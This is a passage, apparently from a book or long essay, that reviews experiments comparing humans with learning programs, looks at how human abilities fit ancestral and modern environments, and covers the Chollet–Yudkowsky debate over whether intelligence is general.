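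The seven environments had from 3 to 9 cells. Subjects had 20 steps in the smallest and 10 more for each extra cell, up to 80 in the largest, for a total of 350. The lists of actions were also longer in larger environments, averaging about one action per cell. At an estimated four seconds per step, a person would need a little over 20 minutes.

The human subjects were 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. In his master's thesis on the same experiment, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) expected their intellectual abilities to be above the population average. The subjects saw the cells as coloured squares and the agents as neutral symbols, so no symbol revealed which agent was Evil, as a skull would have. The instructions told them to collect positive rewards, showed them which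 symbol was theirs and explained that speed didn't count. Q-learning received a description of what each cell contained. It did the same exercises as each person, with the same movements of Good and Evil, but people and Q-learning never interacted.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the humans averaged 0.237. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (P = .506). Neither did significantly better at any network size. A rough 95% confidence interval for the true gap, calculated from the published statistics, runs from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large human lead in these environments, at least for people like the participants, but it can't show that humans and Q-learning were equally good.

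Humans and Q-learning both did worse when the list of actions was more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard compression program could shrink the list, and found that its correlation with reward was −0.26 for humans and −0.44 for Q-learning. In this respect, the test worked as intended for both.

The comparison was uneven. Q-learning has two settings, one for how quickly new experience changes its estimates and one for how much future rewards count. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried 20 values of each, ran all 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions in random environments, and then used settings that did well. The program's settings were therefore suited to this kind of environment, while the people had never seen anything like it. But people can't be reset between exercises, so they could remember earlier ones, which might have helped them or led them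 to expect patterns that were no longer there.

The length of the exercises can also change the ranking. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared Q-learning, run for 10,000 steps per environment, with a program that simply moved to Good's cell whenever Good was within reach. In one network of eight cells, the simple program earned close to 0.5. Q-learning eventually earned about 0.625, but it improved so slowly that the simple program was ahead for much of the run, and a short test would have ranked the simple program first. More steps might also have helped Q-learning against the humans, who found some of the most complex patterns very difficult.

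Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they cautiously concluded that their test was not general enough to show the real difference between it and a human. They thought the sample might be too small, but they mainly suspected the environment distribution. In their view, the universal distribution gives too much weight to very simple patterns and makes rich interaction practically impossible. Good and Evil, for example, never react to the subject. They wanted more weight on environments where knowledge builds up, other agents respond and social abilities help.

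The premise of this argument is that humans are more intelligent, so a test that does not rank them higher must be flawed. That reasoning is acceptable for a comparison with humans, but it is circular for a definition of intelligence meant to be independent of our species.

Legg and Veness explained the result differently. They pointed out that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had built their environments as small networks with random connections and random routes, rather than sampling them from the programs of a universal machine. They suspected that artificial agents cope better than people with simple random patterns of this kind. If they are right, the result is specific to these networks and is only weak evidence against the universal distribution.

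The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it used only one distribution of environments, with one interface for people and another for the program. To show that the distribution was responsible, someone would have to test the same people and program again in richer environments.

Insa Cabrera's thesis changed the environment, but only for programs. He put Q-learning into the same network as the random agent, the rule-following program and an "oracle" program that could see Good's next move. Agents in the same cell each got the full reward, so sharing a cell did not reduce what any of them earned. Q-learning still did worse than when it was alone, while the rule-follower and the oracle did as well as before. Q-learning's table treats every arrangement of agents as a separate situation, and three extra agents in nine cells can be arranged in 729 ways. The best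 way to earn rewards had not changed, but the extra agents made Q-learning's observations much harder to learn from.

### A video game without its familiar cues

The same thing can happen to people when a task looks unfamiliar. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, used a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess while avoiding fire and an angry pink creature. Forty people played it without instructions and finished in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key presses or other inputs. Another forty played a version with the same layout and rules but with unfamiliar textures in place of the pictures, and they needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs.

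A learning program needed about four million inputs for either version. It received a reward only for finishing the game, and standard methods of the time were too slow under that condition, so Dubey and colleagues chose a program that also seeks out new experiences. The program needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did in the familiar version and about 600 times as many in the unfamiliar one. Changing the game's appearance roughly halved the human lead, but people still ranked far ahead of the program.

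To find out which cues mattered, Dubey and colleagues made versions of a larger game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door. All the versions had the same underlying structure, reward and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
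| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
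| All of these visual cues are missing | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key or a spike is saved players a lot of time, but more general expectations helped even more. Of the changes made one at a time, hiding the objects among decoys hurt performance most, because players could no longer assume that anything standing out from the background was worth a visit. Disguising the empty space hurt much less if all platforms still looked alike, because players who had learned to stand on one could recognise the rest.

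Without visual cues, players explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes may be too low, because the people who gave up might have taken longer than those who finished. In a still harder version, Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and shuffled the keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

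The altered versions might have been visually harder for any player, regardless of prior knowledge. Dubey and colleagues checked this with their learning program, making similar changes to the small game because the large one was too hard for it. The program's results did not change significantly when they replaced objects with blocks, added decoys or disguised the empty space. This supports the researchers' view that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew. The check is limited because it used a simpler game and averaged only five successful runs for each result, too few to detect any but fairly large effects.

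The program did need nearly twice as many steps after one change, when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think this was because it processed images with a *convolutional network*, a type of neural network that applies the same pattern detectors all over the picture. This design made the program treat things that look alike as alike, even before it had played any game.

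In one game, prior knowledge reversed the ranking by leading people to score lower than an agent that moved at random. The game showed a robot and a princess, with several rewards hidden in the empty space between and around them. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. The random agent wandered into the hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much. The people were able to reach a goal, but they assumed that the princess was the goal, as she would be in most games, and had no reason to expect the other rewards that counted toward the score.

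The experiments by Dubey and colleagues don't show where the players' knowledge came from. People have to learn that keys open doors, while infants expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months of age. The experiments compared versions of the game, and all the players had both kinds of knowledge when they started.

### Boards with rules and boards without

Dubey and colleagues' main experiments changed the game's appearance but kept its structure. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) varied the structure instead. Its boards all looked alike at the start, but only some followed a simple rule.

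The player sees a grid of 49 tiles, all white except one, which is red. Clicking a white tile turns it red or blue. The aim is to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In the structured set, the red tiles formed a chain, a tree or a loop. A chain, for instance, runs in a straight line through the starting tile, so a player who recognises one knows where to click next.

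Kumar and colleagues then made boards with statistics similar to those of the structured boards, but without using the rules. They trained a neural network to guess the colour of a hidden tile from the other 48. They started with randomly coloured boards, hid one tile at a time and recoloured it using the probability that the network gave for red. After 20 passes over each board, the new boards didn't differ significantly from the structured ones in the balance of red and blue, or in how often neighbouring tiles or groups of three matched.

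Each set had 25 human players, assigned at random, who played 24 boards without practice. Kumar and colleagues also trained separate learning networks on each set for a million rounds and tested them on the boards the people played.

People did better on the structured boards, where they uncovered fewer blue tiles than on the matched ones, while the networks did better on the matched boards. So neither set was harder for everyone. People beat the networks on both sets, so the ranking didn't change.

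The ranking changed only after Kumar and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with a convolutional one, which made it easier for the network to use the positions of nearby tiles. The new network beat people on the matched boards but still lost to them on the structured ones, so which of them came first overall would depend on how the two sets were weighted. People would beat the original network under any weighting.

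People's choices were also consistent with using the rules. In Kumar and colleagues' example, once people had recognised a chain, they followed it without a mistake, while the network kept picking blue tiles. On structured boards, people found red tiles more reliably in the second half of a board than in the first, as expected if they first worked out the shape and then followed it. The network did not improve this way. A few of the matched boards happened to obey one of the rules, and people did better on those than on the rest, but the network's performance did not differ significantly.

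Kumar and colleagues assigned people to the boards at random, so they could attribute the difference in human scores to the boards. The comparison between people and networks is harder to interpret, because they differed in both what they had learned beforehand and how they learned. People had a lifetime of experience with lines, branches and loops but had never played this game, while the networks had trained on a million rounds of it and nothing else. The change of layer is more informative because the boards stayed the same. It shows that the assumptions built into a network can determine whether it beats people on a given set of boards.

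In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with eight rules, including symmetrical patterns, rectangles, pyramids and zigzags. They tested four kinds of network, including a transformer, the design behind most language models. With the results for all the rules combined, people again did better on the structured boards, while every kind of network did better on the matched ones.

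Some rules gave different results. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on their matched versions. The main network, which was similar to the convolutional one in the earlier study, did better on structured boards than on matched ones when the shapes were rectangles or crosses. On the structured boards, people did better than the network for seven of the eight rules, all except crosses.

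The later study gives weaker evidence that networks beat people on matched boards. Its main network was significantly ahead for seven of the eight rules, but when Kumar and colleagues pooled all the rules, the network's lead was small and could easily have been due to chance (P = .341).

The later study also found that some networks trained only on structured boards did better on matched boards, which they had never seen, than on new structured ones. This makes it less likely that the matched boards were easier only because other networks had trained on them. But a neural network produced the matched boards, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have given them patterns that other networks learn more easily than people do. To test this, someone would have to produce boards with the same statistics another way and see whether the networks still did better on them.

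## How human abilities match the environments humans evolved in

People did better in the experiments above when a game looked familiar or its boards followed simple rules. They may have learned during their own lives what to expect, or natural selection may have favoured ancestors whose brains suited such conditions. Either process would make human abilities fit the surroundings people live in now, so a good fit doesn't show whether learning or selection produced it.

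Selection can also leave people with tendencies that don't fit their surroundings. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) describes a mechanism that reduces sexual interest between people who spent their early childhood together. Among our ancestors such children were usually relatives, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and these children also grew up without sexual interest in each other, even though they were suitable partners. Knowledge that does fit present surroundings can come from learning instead of selection, as it must when people know how long a cake takes to bake.

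### What "the ancestral environment" means

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby introduced the term *environment of evolutionary adaptedness* in 1969, in his work on why infants become attached to their caregivers. Many people now take it to mean the African savannah or the Pleistocene. The usual argument for focusing on the Pleistocene, as the philosopher David Buller summarises it, is that our ancestors lived in small groups of hunter-gatherers from 1.8 million to 10,000 years ago, and that the time since then has probably been too short for humans to evolve complex adaptations to farming, let alone to industrial society.

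Tooby and Cosmides define the environment of evolutionary adaptedness as a statistical composite of the conditions that ancestors met, weighted by how often each occurred and how much it affected *fitness*, meaning success in passing on genes. They write that it is "not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". It includes only conditions that mattered to a particular *adaptation*, an inherited trait that spread because it solved a recurring problem better than the alternatives.

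Each adaptation therefore has its own ancestral environment. The one for language covers the period since the first traces of language ability appeared, while the one for the eye goes back much further. Tooby and Cosmides use "Pleistocene" as shorthand for these environments because it covers nearly all human adaptations. One exception is the more recent ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk.

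Critics complained that the concept treats the past as uniform. Tooby and Cosmides replied that a composite can describe any amount of variation. It could specify that the temperature averaged 31.2°C with a standard deviation of 8.1, or that one danger was greater under a full moon.

This composite is a kind of environment distribution, but it weights situations by their consequences as well as their frequency. Suppose an ancestor chose between foods 1,000 times a year and met a venomous snake twice a year. Snakes would make up only about 0.2% of these situations. But if each bad choice of food reduced the ancestor's expected number of children by 0.0001 and each bad response to a snake reduced it by 0.05, a year of bad decisions in either kind of situation would reduce it by 0.1, so the two would have equal weight.

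A situation's weight depends on how much inherited designs differ in fitness there, so a deadly situation in which every design did equally badly would have no weight.

These weights alone would not be suitable for an intelligence test, because an infectious disease may have affected fitness more than any problem an ancestor could solve by thinking. A test designer would have to leave out situations that depended on the immune system or strong teeth, and would need some other principle for deciding which of the rest call for intelligence.

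### Memory and everyday prediction

People cannot keep every memory equally ready for use. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, reasoned that memory would work best if it made whatever people were most likely to need next the easiest to recall. Recording every demand on people's memories was impractical, so they used three substitutes: the words in *New York Times* headlines over 730 days in 1986 and 1987, the words that adults said to children, and the senders of Anderson's own e-mail from March 1985 to December 1989. They counted each appearance of a word or sender as one demand on memory.

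Anderson and Schooler tracked each item's appearances over 100 days (or 100 utterances, for speech to children) and then checked whether it appeared in the next day or utterance. A word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of being there the next day. The corresponding figures were about 15% for speech to children and 18% for e-mail.

Items were also less likely to return the longer they had been absent. The decline followed a *power function*, in which each doubling of the gap reduces the odds by the same fraction. That fraction was between 40% and 44% in the three records.

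Human forgetting has the same general shape. In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published measurements of how much effort people save when they relearn a list of nonsense syllables. In Anderson and Schooler's fitted curve, the saving falls from about 48% after an hour to 21% after 31 days, and each doubling of the delay reduces it by about 8%. The data don't fit the exponential curve many psychologists had expected, in which people lose a constant fraction of what remains each hour.

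The match extends to how the spacing of study sessions affects memory. People who study something twice remember it better on a test soon afterwards if the sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same pattern among words that had been in the headlines exactly twice in 100 days. After a long absence, a word was more likely to return if its two appearances had been far apart, probably because two appearances close together, followed by a long absence, often come from a story that was only briefly in the news.

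The curves match in shape but not in speed, since the odds of a word's return fell much faster than Ebbinghaus's savings. Anderson and Schooler had predicted only the shape, because the speed depends on how one measures memory. They believe the environment gave memory its structure, but acknowledge that someone could still call the match a coincidence. The spacing result makes coincidence less likely, because it is a second, more unusual pattern that appears in all three records.

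Anderson and Schooler's findings are good evidence that human memory fits modern surroundings, but they don't show how the fit arose. Newspapers are far too recent to have shaped memory by natural selection. Selection can explain the match only if information recurred in a similar way in human ancestors' lives, so that a water source visited yesterday, for example, was more likely to matter today than one last visited a month ago. That is plausible, especially since headlines, family speech and e-mail all gave similar curves, but Anderson and Schooler had no ancestral records to check.

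Learning better explains the results of Griffiths and Tenenbaum's *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006). They asked 350 students to predict totals from partial information, such as how much money a film will make altogether if it has made $10 million so far. Each student answered one question on each of five topics.

The best prediction depends on how the quantity is distributed. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so 75 is a reasonable prediction for a man of 18, 39 or 51, while a man of 96 will probably not live much longer. Most films make modest sums and a few make enormous ones, so the best prediction is about one and a half times the takings so far, or $60 million for a film that has made $40 million. For the careers of members of the US House of Representatives, the best prediction adds a fixed number of years to the time already served. Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated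 these predictions from public data, including the takings of 5,302 films and the baking times of 619 cakes, without adjusting anything to match the students' answers.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best predictions for life spans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and the lengths of congressional careers. They were also close for cake baking times, even though these follow an irregular distribution with no simple formula.

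The students did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. They correctly added a roughly constant number of years to the time a pharaoh had already ruled, but they added more than the six and a half or so that would fit the historical data. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a typical reign lasted, and the median answer was 30 years. That mistaken belief would lead people to add about twelve years, which accounted for the error. People had perhaps reasoned from modern monarchs without allowing enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians.

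Our distant ancestors didn't time cakes or track film earnings, so the students must have learned these distributions or worked them out from similar cases. Their mistake about pharaohs supports this, because pharaohs were the topic they had the least experience with. Natural selection may have produced the general ability to learn distributions, but this experiment didn't test that.

The result also doesn't show that any individual student knew a whole distribution. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, suggested that the accuracy came mainly from combining many people's answers, and they built simple rules of thumb to test this. If each student thinks of one or two films and guesses from those, the median guess can be excellent even when the individual guesses are poor. Because each student made only one prediction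 per topic, it is hard to tell from the original results whether individual students were well informed or only the group was. Griffiths et al. (2012) later emphasised that a model of this kind is not a claim about the particular processes inside people's heads.

### Learning problems written by a language model

Counting words in headlines gives the statistics of just one kind of demand on memory. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to write thousands of different problems like those people learn from. The researchers first asked it for pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then for realistic numbers, such as 2,300 calories with a weight of 152. This produced about 10,000 problems of up to 20 examples each, in which the learner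 must predict one quantity from the other. They made similar collections for sorting things into categories and for choosing between two options.

Jagadish and colleagues then trained a transformer on these problems, so that it learned which kinds of relationship were likely. They then kept its connections fixed and gave it new problems, so it could improve only by using the examples it had already seen in the current problem. They compared its answers with human answers in 15 experiments. Many of the comparisons also included a similar network trained on problems whose frequencies researchers had chosen by hand.

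About 75% of the relationships that Claude 2 produced were closest to straight lines, and most of those lines sloped upward. The network trained on these relationships learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, as people do, with average errors of 0.53 and 0.93. Another test used curves that 177 people had drawn through scattered points. This network matched their curves more closely than the network trained on hand-chosen problems did. Its errors were 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 beyond it, compared with 0.026 and 0.042 for the other network.

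The results for categories were more mixed. Six standard problems had the same order of difficulty for the network as for people. But when Jagadish and colleagues compared several models, they estimated that theirs best explained the choices of 43% of people and an older model of categorisation best explained those of 41%, a difference well within the margin of error. Their model had a clearer lead for choices between two options, where it was the best model for 73% of people in one experiment and 63% in another.

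The most useful part of this work is its comparison of similar networks trained on different problems. It suggests that the distribution of problems a learner has met helps explain why it behaves as people do, although the hand-chosen problems may have been a poor alternative.

It is harder to tell whether Claude 2's problems resemble the ones people actually meet, because Claude 2 learned from text that people wrote. If people expect quantities to rise together and write as if they do, a network trained on Claude 2's problems could match human expectations even if those expectations are wrong. Claude 2 was also told at the start of the request that a psychologist wanted to run an experiment, which may have led it to produce textbook relationships.

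Jagadish and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the problems with real data, including 60 datasets for predicting quantities and 28 for sorting things into categories, and found similar statistics. This helps, but people also chose which data to collect and publish, and the researchers kept only the most informative measurements from each dataset. Their earlier paper, *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), made the more cautious claim that language models capture "certain key ecological features".

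Most of the problems Claude 2 generated were about modern life. Many concerned education, health or farming, such as how practice time relates to skill or how rainfall relates to crop yield. The results therefore support the idea that human learning fits people's present surroundings. The network's training could represent a person's childhood or thousands of generations of natural selection, and the experiments do not distinguish between these interpretations.

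### Children, apes and cheats

Comparisons between species give better evidence about inheritance. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. The researchers chose children this young because schooling and writing could not yet have had much effect. Ten tasks involved the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social and included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

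The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right on the physical tasks, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while each ape species got between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outscored both ape species on both kinds of task.

The size of the children's overall lead depends on the mix of tasks. If physical and social tasks count equally, the children score about 71% and the chimpanzees about 51%. If physical tasks make up 90% of the weight, the scores are about 69% and 65%. The chimpanzees would come first on a test that included only the three physical tasks at which they did better than the children, which were following a reward as its location changed, adding amounts together, and using a stick to reach a reward. Each subject had only one attempt with the stick, however.

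A human experimenter tested every subject, so the apes had to read the gestures and intentions of another species. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Chimpanzees might do better at reading other chimpanzees, and the children might do worse at reading them. The gap in social scores shows how well each species deals with humans, and it may not be the same size for social life in general.

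Even so, this experiment is better evidence for selection than the studies of memory and prediction, because the gap appears early and on one kind of task. Learning is also involved, since the children had been talking for about a year and had always lived in human families. Herrmann and colleagues propose that selection favoured skills for learning from other people, and that most distinctively human abilities depend on what children learn from their culture. The experiment supports an inherited difference between the species, but it can't show which ancestral conditions produced it.

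In 1989, Leda Cosmides made a more specific claim about past selection, based on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the *Wason selection task*, a participant sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The correct choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

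Most people choose A and 4. But *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001) notes that people usually choose correctly when the rule is about what someone must do. To check the rule "If someone is drinking beer, they must be over 18", they look at the person with a beer and the person who is 16.

Cosmides argued that people do well when breaking the rule means cheating, or taking a benefit without meeting its requirement. She also reversed some rules to read "If you pay the cost, you take the benefit." People still checked those who had taken the benefit and those who hadn't paid, although logic now called for the other two cards. This suggested that they were looking for cheats and not just reasoning more logically. Exchanging favours is worthwhile only for those who can avoid being exploited, so Cosmides proposed that natural selection had given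 people a specialised ability to detect cheats.

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, attributed the results to how people understand the rule. In their account, people think of testable consequences of the rule, starting with whatever comes to mind most easily. They stop when the rule seems to have a worthwhile point, and then choose the cards that test those consequences. A rule about vowels and even numbers brings to mind a card with both, so people choose A and 4. A rule about drinking brings to mind an underage drinker, because preventing underage drinking is the point of the rule.

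If this is right, people should be able to find the correct cards even when the problem doesn't involve cheating, as long as the case that breaks the rule is the one that matters. Girotto and colleagues gave the same people different versions of a problem and found that the same rule could produce either pattern of choices, whether it described facts or stated what people must do. This is evidence that a special mechanism for social rules isn't necessary, though it doesn't rule one out.

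Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that the specialised mechanism takes over before general comprehension can determine the answer. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task*, rejected this and argued that psychologists had greatly overestimated the task's value for studying reasoning. If comprehension determines which cards people choose, the task provides little evidence for or against an ability to detect cheats.

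Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, offered another explanation, that people choose the cards they expect to be most informative. For example, to check whether a mushroom makes people ill, it makes sense to question people who ate it and people who are ill. Asking every healthy person whether they ate it is logically relevant, but it would take a long time and usually reveal nothing. The choice that psychologists mark as wrong in the laboratory could therefore be a good strategy for the problems people usually meet.

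Even if Cosmides is right that people are especially good at detecting cheats, the card task doesn't show that they inherited this ability. Everyone grows up with rules, promises and people who break them, so participants could have learned it. To support the claim that natural selection produced the ability, researchers would need evidence that it develops in much the same way in people with very different experiences.

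### How much is known about ancestral frequencies

None of these researchers measured how often human ancestors met any kind of problem. In reply to the common complaint that the past cannot be observed directly, Tooby and Cosmides argue that this does not justify substituting present conditions for past ones, and that the present holds plenty of evidence about the past. This evidence includes fossils and also adaptations, since their design reflects the problems they solved.

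Inferring ancestral problems from people's present abilities is a reasonable way to form hypotheses, but it can become circular. If researchers infer from people's skill at detecting cheats that cheating was a serious ancestral problem, they can't then use its seriousness as evidence that the skill is an adaptation. They need evidence of how serious cheating was that doesn't come from the skill itself.

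Such estimates are easier for some conditions than for others. The properties of light haven't changed, so anyone studying the evolution of vision can measure them today. There is much less evidence of how often people cheated, how valuable the things they took were, and how many children their victims lost as a result. A designer who wanted a test weighted like the ancestral environment could be confident about many of its physical regularities, but would largely have to guess how much weight to give social problems.

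## How well humans do in environments their ancestors never met

Ordinary people learn algebra, computer games and how to fly aircraft, though none of these existed for nearly all of human history. Human ability may be much more general than its evolutionary origins suggest, or these new environments may be more like ancestral ones than they look. Which explanation is right affects how far we can trust a human score outside the kinds of environments that produced it.

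### The dispute over whether human intelligence is specialised

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence doesn't exist. This was part of his case against an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine rapidly makes itself more and more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

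According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no problem-solver beats random choice on average over all possible problems. Chollet took this as his first premise and concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem is true but irrelevant, because it gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern. In such a world, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times would be as likely as ever to land tails next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign".

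In a world with patterns, one method can be more general than another. Yudkowsky illustrates this with coin tosses. The table, adapted from his example, shows how often three ways of guessing the next toss are right in the long run.

| | Coin lands heads 73% of the time | Coin lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
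| Guess the side that has come up more often | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Also look for repeating patterns | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

The more general methods get a few early guesses wrong while they learn, but in these four cases they never do worse in the long run. They would do worse only in a world where patterns kept breaking as soon as they appeared, which rarely happens in the real world.

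Chollet's next premise was the observation that every intelligent system we know is specialised, with octopuses specialised in being octopuses and humans in being human. Yudkowsky answered that the human specialism is far broader, since people have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. The Moon was a new environment, but past experience is still a guide to what will happen there. However, the astronauts depended on spacesuits and the work of a great many other people, so the example is better evidence of what a civilisation can do than of what one person's brain can do.

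Chollet also asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, given that it is built for a body with hands and a head that turns. Yudkowsky conceded that the part of the brain that controls movement may be narrow. But he expected that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to fly aircraft with "some simple controls". Neither had an experiment to cite.

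Chollet's last premise was that children who grow up without human company never acquire language or human intelligence. He admitted that the evidence was scarce, but concluded that much of human intelligence lies in culture. Yudkowsky pointed out that human vision also fails to develop properly without light, although the visual part of the brain is no blank slate. A species faces no selection pressure to cope without something that was always there, so we can't tell from these children how much of intelligence comes from outside the brain.

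Chollet made a more careful case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He accepted that the theorem's average over all problems doesn't describe our universe, and asked instead whether human intelligence would extend to every task within it. He compared intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, and humans can climb Everest although their bodies evolved for very different activities, but no amount of fitness would let a person survive on the surface of Venus. He argued that human intelligence likewise extends well beyond the tasks it evolved for but covers only a small part of all conceivable tasks.

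Chollet's best example is a puzzle about routes. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route through the same points, they do worse than a simple rule of always going next to the farthest point left. Chollet attributes the difference to evolution, because navigation rewards short routes. But people also get no practice at finding long ones, so the result doesn't settle whether evolution or experience is responsible.

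Much of this dispute is about how to weight environments. Chollet says that human bodies are unfit for almost all of the universe "by volume", and that human minds are unfit for the large majority of conceivable tasks. He is right if every cubic kilometre or every conceivable task counts equally. Yudkowsky gives more weight to environments that the real world tends to produce, and under those weights humans look very general. Neither weighting is a mistake, but they measure different kinds of generality.

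### Three meanings of "new"

The two men also had different kinds of novelty in mind. Flying an aircraft is new to the species, though routine for a pilot with thirty years' experience. A first language is new to the baby learning it, but humans have used language long enough for natural selection to prepare babies for it.

An environment can also differ in structure from anything our ancestors met. Chollet's example is four-dimensional space. People are excellent at navigation and shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do them in four. An extreme case is Yudkowsky's imaginary universe in which each measurement of an electron's charge is unrelated to the last, so no amount of intelligence would help.

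Yudkowsky's examples of human success and Chollet's examples of failure can both be correct, because Yudkowsky's are new to the species while Chollet's are mostly new in structure. This doesn't explain why people cope so well with things that are new only to the species.

### An inherited ability to deal with novelty

One explanation is that natural selection favoured people who could solve unfamiliar problems. Kanazawa (2004), in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, described ancestral life as so stable that inherited mechanisms could handle nearly all of it. Occasionally something unprecedented happened, such as lightning setting fire to the bush near the camp or a flash flood cutting someone off from their band, and those who could reason their way out were more likely to survive. Almost everything around us except other people is now new to the species, so we need this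 ability all the time.

Kanazawa equated this ability with *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He predicted that people with high *g* would be better at problems that are new to the species but no better at old ones, so an advantage on old problems would be evidence against his view.

Some of his evidence came from the card task described earlier, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Students who solved an abstract version averaged 1,270 on the SAT, an American college admission test, and those who failed averaged 1,187. When the rule was a social one, the gap shrank from 83 points to 36 in one test and 9 in another.

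Kanazawa also analysed a large American survey that included a ten-word vocabulary test. Among about 20,000 people, vocabulary had a correlation of 0.53 with years of schooling, close to zero with ever having married, and −0.12 with number of children. This is poor evidence because schools teach vocabulary, and the number of children people have depends on how many they want. Kanazawa notes that very bright people may not want to marry or have children.

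*General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2011) tested the prediction more directly, by giving 70 card problems to 112 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. Some problems used rules about exchanges, such as washing a motorcycle in return for borrowing it. Others used rules about danger, such as wearing a wetsuit in cold water, and the rest used arbitrary rules, such as keeping diet soda in purple containers. Every rule came with a realistic story, so the arbitrary problems were no harder to imagine than the others.

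The students solved the exchange and danger problems more often and more quickly, as one would expect if people are better prepared for them. But students who did well on one kind of problem also did well on the others, and their overall accuracy rose with g. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that g helps with familiar problems too, contrary to Kanazawa's prediction. They also cite a 2008 study in which everyone who solved an abstract version of the task also solved a social one, compared with 28% of those who failed the abstract version. The doubts about whether the card task measures reasoning or just how people understand the rule apply to the evidence on both sides.

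Kaufman and colleagues add that rare emergencies affect too few people to exert steady selection pressure. They think general reasoning more likely evolved to handle any situation too complex or unpredictable for a ready-made response, including everyday life in a large social group.

In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, Borsboom and Dolan (2006) object to the theory on logical grounds. An adaptation such as the heart is a mechanism inside each person, whereas g describes how people differ from one another, so nobody could discover it by studying one person. They compare g with birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help explain differences in health, athletic ability and survival, but birth weight isn't a mechanism inside the body. Correlations with g therefore can't show that humans have a special mechanism for novelty. In *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be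 integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggests*, Penke, Borsboom and colleagues also reject the claims that g is an adaptation and that it is adapted to novelty.

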